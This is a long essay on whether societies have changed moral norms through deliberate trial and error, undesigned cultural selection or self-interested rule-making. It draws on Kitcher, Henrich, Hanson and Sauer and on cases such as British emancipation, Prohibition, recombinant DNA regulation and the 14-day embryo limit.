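Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, traces moral experiments back much further. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he suggests that people have been working out morality together for at least fifty thousand years. His *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) starts from what he calls psychological altruism, the ability to adjust one's wishes to fit what others seem to want. This ability let our ancestors live in groups, but it often failed. One member of a band would take food that another needed, a fight would follow, and the band would spend hours making peace. He thinks people began to agree on rules to prevent such failures, probably starting with rules about sharing and violence.

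Solving one problem created others. A rule that everyone should have enough food gave a band a reason to divide up its work and store a surplus. The band could then gain by trading with another band across the river, but only if its members stopped attacking those outsiders. Bands that learned to trade peacefully did well, and the idea spread that outsiders deserve some protection.

Kitcher acknowledges that this is a story about how morality could have developed, since there is very little evidence about how it did. The story shows that a morality as complex as ours could have grown out of simple rules without divine revelation or philosophical discovery, but it can't show that prehistoric people learned from their experiments. Parts of it would also work if nobody had judged any results, because a rule can spread by undesigned selection when the bands that follow it thrive.

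He compares moral progress to progress in transport. Engineers can improve transport by making journeys faster or safer, without a picture of the perfect transport system. Similarly, a moral change is progressive if it helps morality serve its function better. That function was originally to remedy failures of altruism. Different functions can conflict, as speed and safety do. For instance, encouraging people to develop their talents can make it harder to keep everyone equal.

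Kitcher's best-documented case is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of a woman. He did so, felt uneasy, talked to other Quakers and eventually spent much of his life campaigning against slavery. Kitcher finds no moment of discovery in Woolman's journal. Woolman argues carefully about Christian duty but gives no graphic account of how slaveholders treated slaves and portrays no enslaved individual in depth. Kitcher concludes that progress came through conversation, although a flawed one that excluded the slaves.

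Woolman's case fits the skeptic's argument less well than one might expect, because conscience seems to have moved him rather than self-interest or familiarity. But it is not a good example of learning from experiments either, since as far as his journal shows, he did not change his mind by comparing how slavery and freedom affected people.

### Why Kitcher proposes a method

Kitcher allows that moral progress may have been very rare. In *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, a review of Kitcher's 2021 book, Kellogg (2022) reports that Kitcher considers past progress unnecessarily slow and unsteady. Much of it also depended on chance and involved bloodshed. Woolman's antislavery campaign began because he happened to feel uneasy about one contract, and ending slavery in the United States took a civil war.

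Kitcher's proposal for doing better is a method that he calls democratic contractualism. Its eleven principles come down to roughly these steps:

1. Someone objects to a situation that the accepted morality permits, as women did when they could not vote.
2. Well-informed representatives of different points of view, who are disposed to sympathise with the complaint, decide whether it is urgent.
3. Representatives of everyone affected discuss what to do. They rely on the best available information and treat one another as equals.
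4. They look for a response that all of them can endorse.
5. Later inquiries can reopen the question. A change counts as progress only if it would survive an endless series of justified changes after it.
6. Even when nobody complains, society periodically checks whether it is wrongly restricting what some group may aspire to.

Kitcher includes the last step because people can come to accept their own subordination, and a method that relied on complaints would then miss it. When groups can't agree, he also allows them to live by different answers for a time, within limits, as in Mill's experiments in living.

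Kitcher thinks the history of moral progress contains rough approximations to this conversation, but he finds them selectively. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes his advice to compress the history and "focus only on the heroes". That is sensible for someone designing a better procedure, but it won't show how norms usually changed. Kellogg quotes a commentator in Kitcher's book who objects that much moral progress has been a history of power, not conversation.

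Kitcher's concession also changes what he and the skeptic disagree about. If progress was rare, the skeptic could be right about most of the past (premise 2). But Kitcher could still reject premise 1 by arguing that a few successes taught people how to do better, and that this knowledge is worth protecting.

### Whether lessons survive new circumstances

Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that Kitcher can count on progress over the long run. They argue that scientists can converge on one set of theories because the laws of nature stay the same during testing, whereas the conditions that make a norm useful change. Equal sharing helps when food is moderately scarce, but if there is only enough to keep one of two people alive, it may kill both, and if food were unlimited, the norm would serve no purpose. Norms might therefore cycle indefinitely. They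 add that, since farming began, rulers have imposed many norms by force, and that these often made failures of altruism worse.

This is a serious problem for Kitcher's idea that moral truths are the ones that would last through endless progress. It matters less for the question here. A farmer can learn which crops grow best in the present climate even if the climate will be different in two hundred years. But if circumstances change before people have learned much about them, they never benefit from what they learned.

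In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina apply Dewey's model to situations changed by technology. They treat values as tools that people carry over from earlier situations and use to notice what matters morally, judge it and decide what to do. A new technology can create a situation in which the old tools work badly. People may then reinterpret a value for that case, change it more lastingly, or develop a new one. They use "value adaptation" only for lasting changes to existing values, a narrower meaning than the one used here.

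Privacy is a good example. Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek had earlier studied online comments about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small camera and display. People used to notice when someone pointed a camera at them, and the glasses made that harder. The older idea of privacy had left vague whether one objects to being filmed at all, to being filmed unknowingly, or only to what strangers later do with the film, and people now have to choose.

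The pragmatist model explains well why a new device would make people rethink an old value, but it doesn't show that they learned their new view from experience. If people stop objecting to cameras in glasses, they may have found that the harms were small, or they may have got used to the cameras. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to know what people had learned about the harms, and whether those who learned most changed their minds most.

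### Evidence that results changed norms

The skeptic can agree with the pragmatists about how people *ought* to revise their norms. To defeat premise 2, pragmatists have to show that results often did change norms, and that pressure alone would not have done the same. They can check this by asking what would have happened under the same pressure with different results.

Women's suffrage in the United States, which Kellogg describes, looks like a promising case. Opponents had argued that women were too delicate for such a change. Women then entered the workforce in large numbers towards the end of the First World War, which undercut the argument, and the Nineteenth Amendment gave them the vote in 1920. If their war work persuaded legislators, it was an experiment that changed a norm, though nobody had designed it as one. But women had also campaigned for decades. If legislators would have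 given way to the campaign even if the war work had gone badly, the result of that work made no difference. Letters from legislators who changed sides might show whether the war work persuaded them.

Cases in which a trial disappointed its own supporters would be even more informative. If they had the power to keep the arrangement but gave it up because of its results, their interests can't easily explain the change.

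Anderson would probably object that pressure and learning are hard to separate, because the powerful often ignore results until someone makes them look. This is a fair point, so pragmatists can use cases that involved pressure, as long as the pressure won people a hearing and the norm that followed depended on what those people reported.

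## A third view, that customs were selected without anyone planning them

A third view holds that communities can end up with useful customs even if nobody compared the results, because communities with worse customs copied their neighbours, shrank or broke up. Skeptics and pragmatists disagree about whether societies learned from results, but both usually assume that norms improve reliably only if somebody learns.

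The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson stated the first half of the idea in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), writing that nations "stumble upon establishments" that result from human action but not from human design. This explains how an institution could exist without a designer, but not why it would be any good. Nobody designed the spread of farming, for example, and it left early farmers worse fed.

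Other writers had traced values to either biology or reason. In his 1978 lecture "The Three Sources of Human Values", the economist Friedrich Hayek proposed a third source between them, the rules that people learn from one another without having invented them and usually without knowing what they are for. Trading with outsiders and lending money at interest, for example, began as breaches of customary rules. The people who broke them did not foresee the wider benefits, but groups that tolerated the new practices prospered and grew. Hayek conceded in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that long survival doesn't make a tradition good, any more than it gives cockroaches moral value.

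### How copying could build useful customs

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson have worked out in much more detail how this could happen. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, give the example of a young hunter who doesn't know how long his arrows should be. He copies the average length of the arrows used by the three most successful hunters in the community. If everyone learns this way and one length works best, arrows will usually approach that length over the generations, even if nobody understands why it works best.

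The full account has four parts:

1. People copy imperfectly and occasionally try something new, so customs vary.
2. Learners prefer to copy people who are skilled, healthy, rich or respected. They often can't tell what caused the success, so they copy useless habits too, but the useful ones should turn up more often among the people they copy.
3. Some learners also favour whatever most people around them do.
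4. Groups with different customs compete. Some grow, conquer others or attract imitators, and their customs spread.

The third part, copying the majority, differs from the random copying behind drift, which leaves a custom's expected share constant. Suppose each newcomer looks at three people and does what at least two of them do. If 60 percent of a village follows a norm, a newcomer adopts it about 65 percent of the time, and about 72 percent in the next round. A norm with 40 percent support falls to about 35 percent. Copying the majority therefore strengthens any common norm, good or bad. It also keeps villages different from one another, even when people move between them, and the theory's competition between groups depends on those differences.

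Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, stress that each person has to contribute very little. Most people copy others, a few make a small sensible change, and copying preserves that change for someone else to build on. Their example closest to values is American churches. Ambitious preachers start many small sects, and most never grow beyond their first members. The celibate Shakers failed to recruit enough followers, while the Methodists and Mormons became major churches. But success here means gaining and keeping members, which a church can do whether or not its moral teaching is good.

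### Fish taboos in Fiji

Joseph and Natalie Henrich studied a custom on Yasawa Island in Fiji that seems to have protected people who could not explain it. Pregnant and breastfeeding women there avoid several sea animals, including sharks, moray eels and barracuda. Large predatory reef fish can carry ciguatera, an algal poison that builds up along the food chain. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites the Fijian research as finding that the taboos cut women's chance of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30 percent.

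Women learn the taboos from older relatives and respected older women. If those who avoided the most poisonous fish had healthier pregnancies, others had more reason to copy them, and the list of forbidden animals could improve without anyone connecting it with a toxin. When the Henrichs asked for reasons, many women said they didn't know or that it was simply the custom. Others said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin.

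Some Fijians, however, know a good deal about fish poisoning. In *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji*, informants name the dangerous species and say that one kind of moray eel may be toxic all year, and another when an edible sea worm is in season. The taboo could therefore have begun partly as sensible advice whose reasons later generations forgot.

One success is also weak evidence that the process is reliable. Women in South Africa's Eastern Cape avoid fish, potatoes and peaches during pregnancy, but *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* notes that nobody has established a link between these foods and the harms the women fear. Elsewhere, taboos on milk, eggs and fruit leave pregnant women undernourished. *Food taboos* finds that some taboos in Papua New Guinea protect health, while others seem to reserve certain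 foods for one section of society. To estimate how often selection produces useful customs, researchers would have to sample customs without knowing in advance which ones worked.

The best argument for trusting unexplained customs comes from bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for days before eating it. A cook who dropped the slowest steps might notice nothing wrong for years, because low doses of cyanide cause harm gradually. If she kept only the steps whose benefits she could see, she would probably poison her family. Deliberate trial and error can therefore do worse than copying a custom when harm appears late.

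*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, however, that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works will struggle to adapt it when their materials or surroundings change. Manioc illustrates a related problem. Portuguese traders took the plant to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and after several centuries of selection, cyanide poisoning from manioc still harms people in parts of Africa.

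### An experiment with a wheel

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it. Students in France tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight on each of its four spokes closer to the centre or further out. Each student had five attempts. The students formed chains of five, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

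The wheels became faster along the chains, but the students' understanding did not improve. Derex and colleagues tested understanding by asking students which of two wheels would go faster. In a second version, students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels again improved, but the theories were usually incomplete and tended to narrow what the next student tried.

This is good evidence that people can improve something without knowing why it works. It is weaker evidence for undesigned selection, because every student was trying to make the wheel faster, observed its speed and revised the arrangement. That is deliberate trial and error without a correct theory, so the experiment also partly supports the pragmatists, whose view requires people to judge results but not to know what caused them.

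Later work complicates the finding. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another study with the same set-up in which understanding did help performance. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the participants had all learned some physics at school and worked in an artificial setting, unlike prehistoric people making bows or tracking animals.

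A wheel is also an imperfect model of a moral norm. The students learned the wheel's speed within moments and agreed that faster was better, whereas a rule about marriage may take decades to show its effects, and people disagree about which effects count. A student could change the wheel without anyone else's cooperation, but someone who breaks a norm may face punishment even if the alternative would be better for everyone. Bad norms, unlike slow wheels, have also benefited many people.

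### How long competition between groups takes

Competition between groups is the part of the theory that could favour norms good for a whole group, but it is also the slowest part. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) used records of how often groups in New Guinea disappeared to estimate that this competition would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single beneficial trait.

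A simplified calculation shows why a useful norm spreads slowly even where groups compete fiercely. *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that 18 percent of clans among the Mae Enga, a people of the New Guinea highlands, disappeared in each 25-year generation. In the calculation, only clans without the norm disappear, and the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers.

1. In each generation, 82 percent of the clans without the norm survive, along with all the clans that have it.
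2. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it therefore grows by a factor of 1/0.82, or about 1.22, per generation.
3. For the norm to spread from 10 percent of clans to 90 percent, this ratio must grow from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81.
4. That takes about 22 generations, or roughly 550 years. Spreading from 1 percent to 99 percent takes about 1,160 years.

In reality, clans also disappear through bad luck and other causes unrelated to any one norm, so a norm would usually take longer to spread. Such competition could have shaped the customs of early farmers, but it is too slow to explain why so many countries abolished slavery or gave women the vote within one or two centuries.

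A group can adapt faster by copying successful neighbours before it collapses. But it has to see which customs caused the success, and Boyd and Richerson note that customs spread less easily when outsiders can't try them or observe their effects. They give family organisation as an example, and think this difficulty helps explain why people depart from family customs so cautiously. Many of the norms in dispute here are also hard for outsiders to try or assess, so selection has probably worked less well on them than on boats or arrows.

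### Why copying also spreads harmful customs

Boyd and Richerson accept that some bad customs survive this process. A young hunter in the Aleutian Islands can't test every possible kayak, so he does best by accepting most of what his elders do, but this also leaves him open to harmful beliefs. They compare this credulity to rejecting food that tastes bitter, a useful rule that still lets some poisons through and excludes some good food. People could become harder to fool, but only by giving up some of the benefits of copying.

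Copying successful people can even make a harmful custom spread and worsen. Chudek and colleagues describe how tattooing in Polynesia was expensive, and each session caused 8 to 12 days of inflammation and fever, which were sometimes fatal. Because few people could bear the expense and illness, tattoos became a sign of prestige. Others copied the people who had them, and competition for prestige made the tattoos larger and more dangerous.

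Chudek and colleagues also describe how useless medical treatments can spread. A patient whose treatment fails may stay ill and keep using it for longer, giving other people more time to see and copy it. Many patients eventually give up the treatment, but new ones can replace them. Punishment can similarly preserve harmful norms, since people may obey a rule to avoid a penalty whether or not the rule benefits them.

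Undesigned selection therefore corrects errors only under certain conditions. It tends to remove a harmful norm when the harm makes people visibly less successful than others nearby, or makes their group weaker than neighboring groups. A norm that harms only people whom nobody copies, as slavery could, may last indefinitely, especially if it makes the group richer or better at war.

### Rules designed by the people who enforce them

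A rule can benefit a whole group without having come from competition between groups. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, argue that people often know what a rule will do and enforce the ones that suit them. They accept that successful groups sometimes spread their customs. But they object that standard models treat punishment as equally burdensome for everyone and assume that enforcers don't care whether they gain from a rule. In such models almost any rule can become stable, and only competition between groups selects the good ones.

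Singh and colleagues predict instead that a rule will reflect who can enforce it and how far their interests overlap with everyone else's. When a Cheyenne man borrowed another man's horse without permission, the chiefs settled the quarrel and banned such borrowing. A borrower who tried to keep a horse would get a whipping. The rule helped almost everyone, and the chiefs understood its purpose. In Madagascar, by contrast, taboos forbade children to eat before their father or to bring a legal case against him, even if he was in the wrong.

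A shift of power within a group should change the rules quickly if enforcers determine them, but not if competition between groups does. Young Enga men obtained shotguns and assault rifles in the 1990s, and the rules that had limited warfare broke down soon afterwards. Enga leaders later began to restore some control. This fits what Singh and colleagues predict, although new weapons might have upset the old rules whoever held them.

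A comparison of nineteen Polynesian societies gives broader support. Where chiefs could easily use force against their own people, the rules directed more food to the chiefs and took property rights from commoners. This correlation can't show whether the force or the rules came first, since chiefs who receive more food can also support more enforcers. Singh and colleagues selected many of their other cases as illustrations, so those cases show that self-interested design happens but not how common it is.

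Their account also explains how a bad norm can spread quickly through copying. After Reconstruction, the period that followed the American Civil War, Southern states borrowed racial segregation laws from one another and added their own. Legislators copied what worked, which they judged by whether it served the people in power.

More equal groups can design useful rules too. Singh and colleagues cite fishermen at Alanya in Turkey who, over about ten years, developed a system of random assignment and regular switching to prevent conflict and overfishing. This comes close to deliberate trial and error. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) go further and argue that the ability to negotiate rules was a key driver of the growth of large societies. A useful institution is therefore evidence for undesigned selection only if the people who made or kept the rule plausibly didn't see its benefit.

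### Hanson's argument that selection has weakened

Hanson accepts that selection without planning once kept cultures well adapted, but thinks it no longer does. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on a winding road only if the driver can correct the steering quickly enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection keeps norms adaptive only if there is enough variety among cultures, and enough pressure on failing ones, relative to how fast circumstances and norms change.
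2. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease put them under strong pressure, while their circumstances changed slowly.
3. Since then, national cultures and then a shared world elite culture have replaced most of this variety. Wealth and peace mean that cultures rarely die. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists promote new norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.
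4. So the norms that people can't easily vary on their own have probably been becoming less adaptive.

The last step does not apply to technology or business, where a single firm can try something new and fail without the whole culture failing too.

Hanson is therefore skeptical about recent centuries but not about all of history. He can agree that nobody was being careful and still think people have lost something useful.

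The second step is less secure than it looks. Hanson says that neighbours quickly replaced a peasant culture that went wrong, but Soltis and colleagues estimate that competition between groups takes many centuries to spread one trait. Their estimate is based on New Guinea clans, which may be a poor guide to European or Chinese peasants, who lived under states. But the explanation by Singh and colleagues also applies to those peasants, since landlords and officials could enforce rules that served their own interests.

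Falling fertility is Hanson's clearest evidence for the last step, because a culture whose members have too few children will shrink unless it recruits outsiders. His other examples, such as heavy regulation and high spending on medicine, depend more on disputed judgments about how much is too much.

In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that modern people prefer general principles to specific rituals, and that principles are harder to copy accurately because each learner has to infer them from what others do. He thinks the errors often don't cancel out, because so many people learn from the same films, songs and famous events. If he is right, chance could change the values of even a large country.

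One reader of that post asked whether people would be better off if culture had stopped changing in 1500. Changes such as the end of chattel slavery look like improvements, and they look directional, as Huemer argued. Hanson partly answers this by using "drift" in a broader sense that includes predictable change. He suggests that as selection weakens, people return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion and self-control.

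This explains only part of the direction in which values changed. According to Cofnas, foragers seldom treated neighbouring peoples as equals, so a return to their habits would not obviously make people care about foreigners or oppose slavery on another continent.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why any of this is a problem. It argues that if the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years, eventually replace today's dominant culture, then selection is working as it always has. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, and that the fall of a global culture would do widespread damage. His worry about losing what people now value is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the new norms would be morally worse.

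### Sauer's case for moral progress

The philosopher Hanno Sauer is much more optimistic about the same centuries. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement. Each generation inherits norms and institutions and passes on some more readily than others, and he thinks this filtering favours the morally better ones. On his account, the process has no final goal, and setbacks remain possible. Progress accumulates because institutions preserve it, as a boat-building tradition preserves the discoveries of earlier builders. A citizen can benefit from a right to a fair trial without knowing why anyone first demanded it.

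Sauer thinks several things drive this progress, including technology, scientific findings, social movements and the growth of societies. When a society grows, for example, more people cooperate, and on fairer terms, and prejudice against outsiders weakens. He also includes experiments in living, which can show people that a norm they thought inevitable is unnecessary. His account therefore combines deliberate learning with selection that nobody planned. It also needn't rely on the slow disappearance of whole groups, since a movement or a scientific discovery can change norms within a lifetime.

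It is hard to show why selection should favour norms that are morally better and not merely useful to those who pass them on. Growth can bring outsiders into a society as equals, but the plantation economies of the Americas grew by bringing them in as slaves. Institutions can preserve oppressive rules as well as rights. Sauer can answer that oppression creates resistance and that knowledge undermines the prejudices that support oppression, but the explanation then depends largely on protest and learning, which Anderson and Kitcher also rely on.

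Sauer and Hanson disagree less than they seem to, because Sauer asks whether norms have become morally better and Hanson asks whether they help a culture last. Norms could become fairer while the societies that hold them have too few children to replace themselves. The fairer norms would then survive only if faster-growing groups adopted them.

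## Whether trials were watched and their results acted on

If societies ever changed their norms by deliberate trial and error, it should be easiest to find in reforms that people treated as trials at the time. Four candidates are British emancipation after 1833, Prohibition in the United States, the early rules on recombinant DNA, and British law on embryo research.

### British emancipation after 1833

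Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, presented the government's plan to emancipate enslaved people to the House of Commons in May 1833. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he called it a "mighty experiment" whose result would greatly influence other countries, and said the welfare of millions of people enslaved elsewhere might depend on it. *The Mighty Experiment* (2002), by the historian Seymour Drescher, also treats British emancipation as a massive social experiment.

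The plan had two stages. King's Collections explains that children under six became free on 1 August 1834, while everyone else could be made to serve as an "apprentice" for four to six years. Apprentices worked unpaid for their former owners for three quarters of the working week, earned wages for the rest, and could save up to buy their freedom early. The owners received £20 million in compensation. Salaried magistrates supervised the system, and *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) describes how planters lost the power to punish their workers.

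Apprenticeship was meant to turn slaves into wage workers, and it would show whether they worked for pay when they had some choice. Full freedom would then test Adam Smith's claim that free workers cost less in the end than slaves because they have an interest in their own work. The historian Allen Guelzo, reviewing Drescher's book, writes that abolitionists wanted the West Indies to prove Smith right about self-interest.

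Some MPs thought the plan was poorly designed. According to Hansard, one complained that no mighty experiment had ever received so little consideration. Alexander Baring, a banker, called the plan a doubtful experiment, and Hansard records an opponent mocking him for wanting slavery in Jamaica and free labour in Trinidad. Baring's scheme would have let Parliament compare free labour with slavery, but only by leaving some 300,000 people enslaved. Antigua allowed a comparison without keeping anyone enslaved. Its assembly freed everyone in 1834 without an apprenticeship, and its estates kept going, which suggested that the intermediate stage was unnecessary.

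Nobody had asked the apprentices whether they accepted the terms. In August 1834, some of them stopped work in Essequibo, part of British Guiana. News of the £20 million had reached the plantations, and EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* describes apprentices who assumed the money had bought their freedom. The colonial authorities hanged a man named Damon as the leader of the protest.

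Other apprentices eventually got a hearing. In 1837 James Williams, an apprentice from Jamaica, published an account of floggings and of the treadmill in the workhouse. An official inquiry took evidence from other apprentices and confirmed most of it, and British campaigners who toured the islands brought back similar reports. Hansard lists dozens of petitions from one day in March 1838 calling for the immediate end of apprenticeship.

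Much of the argument in Parliament that spring was about how the system had worked. Critics said that planters had taken the money and broken the conditions attached to it. According to Hansard, one critic added that the people with most at stake had never been parties to the supposed contract, and defenders replied that Parliament should remedy the breaches but that going further would be unjust to the planters. In March the Commons voted against ending apprenticeship. In May it voted in favour by a majority of three, but the government declined to act.

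The colonial assemblies then ended apprenticeship themselves on 1 August 1838. Domestic and skilled apprentices were due to go free that day anyway, and planters feared unrest if field workers had to continue for two more years. The evidence of abuse probably helped end the system early, since the petitioners complained about the abuse, but the fear of unrest might have been enough without it.

### Why low sugar output did not bring slavery back

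Full freedom disappointed many who had expected Smith to be right. Within a decade Jamaica's sugar output was roughly half what it had been under slavery, and British Guiana's had also fallen steeply. But output held steady or grew a little in Barbados and Antigua.

The difference had a lot to do with spare land. Barbados and Antigua had little, so most freed people had to go on working for planters. Country Studies' *Caribbean Islands* describes people elsewhere settling in free villages, pooling money to buy bankrupt estates, or squatting on vacant land and growing food. Sugar output was therefore a bad measure of whether free labour worked, since it could fall because free people worked less efficiently or because they had left plantation work for something better.

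Planters also interfered with the trial. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2024) argues that they used their power over legislatures, courts and police to stop freed people earning a living away from the plantations, which kept wages down. Where sugar became less profitable, planters spent less on coercion and wages rose. In the Virgin Islands, for example, hurricanes destroyed the plantations, while in Barbados sugar still made up 85 percent of exports after its price had fallen by a third in thirty years. If this is right, the islands that still grew sugar, and so looked like successes for free labour, may have been the ones where planters coerced workers most.

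Anderson seems right that freed people helped to set the terms of labour. But the ban on slavery itself was hardly a trial, because Britain kept it even when the results Parliament had been told to watch were bad.

There are several reasons for this. Most abolitionists thought slavery was wrong regardless of its effect on sugar production, and had used Smith's argument mainly to reassure people who cared more about sugar. The Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) describes how British opponents of slavery went in different directions after 1833 but remained influential. Re-enslaving hundreds of thousands of people would also have meant war, as Napoleon had found in Haiti, and taxpayers had already paid for their freedom.

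Britain changed other policies instead. *Emancipation to Indenture* notes that before 1840 the Colonial Office rejected, on humanitarian grounds, public schemes to ship contract workers from Africa and Asia to the West Indies. It later allowed them, and planters brought in large numbers of Indian workers on terms that some historians call a new system of slavery. In 1846 Parliament also began to phase out the higher duties on foreign sugar, although slaves in Cuba and Brazil grew much of it. A bad result weakened Britain's scruples about other people's labour and about where its sugar came from, but Britain kept the ban on slavery in its own colonies.

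Some people did want to reconsider more than that. In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle complained that black West Indians were living comfortably on pumpkins while the sugar cane went uncut, and argued that they should be compelled to work. John Stuart Mill replied that work had no value in itself and that nobody existed to produce spices for other people. Carlyle and Mill agreed fairly closely about what had happened to the sugar crop but disagreed about what emancipation was for, so more years of crop returns would not have helped them decide whether it had failed.

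### Prohibition in the United States

The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks from January 1920, but not drinking them. In 1928 Herbert Hoover, soon to be president, described the policy as a great social and economic experiment with a noble motive. Many states had already tried their own bans, and supporters of the national ban had expected it to reduce drunkenness, poverty and crime.

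People drank less under Prohibition, at least at first. Illegal sales weren't recorded, so in 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from arrests for drunkenness and deaths from drink. They found that consumption dropped to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. Deaths from cirrhosis of the liver were low throughout the 1920s, but most of the fall had come before 1920. Smugglers grew rich, policemen took bribes, and people died from drinking industrial alcohol that the government had ordered manufacturers to poison to make it undrinkable.

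These results were publicly known, and some of them changed the minds of people who had supported the ban. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, had favoured Prohibition because she thought it would protect her sons. In 1929 she founded a women's organisation for repeal, which eventually claimed more than a million members. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a teetotaller whose family had helped pay for the campaign for Prohibition, came out against it in 1932. He wrote that drinking had increased, that illegal bars had replaced saloons and that respect for the law had declined. Neither had an obvious financial reason to change sides, so they are the sort of disappointed supporters the pragmatists need as examples.

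Official judgment was more muddled. In January 1931, a commission that Hoover had appointed, led by the lawyer George Wickersham, reported that enforcement of Prohibition was failing badly. It still opposed repeal, although several members attached statements calling for revision or repeal.

The case that interests drove the repeal of Prohibition rests mainly on timing. Most of the failures were visible by 1928, yet that year voters elected Hoover over Al Smith, an open critic of Prohibition. During the Depression, federal income tax receipts fell by about two thirds between 1930 and 1933, which made a tax on beer very attractive. Taxes on drink had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue before the income tax arrived in 1913. The economists Donald Boudreaux and A. C. Pritchard have argued that the government could afford Prohibition only while the income tax did well, and gave it up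 when it needed the money. Wealthy opponents such as Pierre du Pont also openly hoped that drink taxes would lower their own taxes.

The need for tax revenue probably determined when repeal happened, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a huge postal poll by the magazine *The Literary Digest* in early 1930, before the worst of the Depression, most people who replied already wanted to change or repeal the law, although they were not a representative sample. The revenue argument also depended on a result of the trial, because if Prohibition had stopped people drinking, there would have been no large illegal trade to tax.

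Ordinary people had more say in repealing Prohibition than in adopting it. State legislatures had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, and Congress then failed to redistribute its seats after the 1920 census, which left the growing cities, where opposition was strongest, underrepresented. For the Twenty-first Amendment, Congress required ratification by state conventions. Most states had voters elect the delegates, and nearly three in four voters supported repeal, which took effect in December 1933.

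It's less clear that any deep value changed. People who thought that drunkenness ruined families could keep that belief and still vote for repeal if they concluded that a national ban was a bad way to prevent drunkenness. The amendment also left each state free to keep its own ban, and Mississippi kept one until 1966.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the work after colleagues raised concerns. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria genes for new toxins or antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, researchers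 complied.

About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They recommended letting most experiments resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The riskier ones would need sealed laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines for the scientists it funded.

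Over the next few years researchers tried to find out whether the dangers were real. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. A team at NIH tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely became infected, and the virus alone was far more infectious. NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, and within a few years most experiments were exempt from the strictest rules or from all of them.

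The process here comes closer to the definition of deliberate trial and error than in the first two cases. People adopted a cautious rule because they lacked knowledge, gathered some of it, and revised the rule. But the people who judged the results also wanted to do the experiments. By 1979 money was also at stake, because the company Genentech had used the technique to make human insulin and other countries were competing. The historian Susan Wright has argued that these pressures were a major reason the rule was relaxed, and that scientists drew wider conclusions from the Falmouth meeting than its evidence supported.

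Biologists' self-interest explains the later relaxing of the rules better than it explains the pause in 1974. If they had wanted only to do their experiments, they would hardly have started by asking one another to stop. Their willingness to stop then is some reason to think that an alarming result in 1978 would have kept the rules strict, though not a conclusive one, because by 1978 they had more to lose.

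People living near the laboratories had much less say. The organisers of Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was an exception. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse and a businessman, questioned experts on both sides. The board decided the work could go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This shows that people outside a field can judge a technical trial, although the inquiry had little effect on national rules.

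### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now keep human embryos alive outside the body, and no law regulated what they did with them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research on embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilisation, under a licensing authority set up by law. Three of its sixteen members opposed any research on embryos.

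The fourteen-day limit came from argument rather than from a trial. At about fourteen days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins, which some people take to mean that an individual has begun to exist. Warnock also wanted a rule nobody could misread, and later said an advantage of a number of days was that everyone could count them. People would have learned little from a trial at the time, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. It was 2016 before two teams came within a day or two of the limit.

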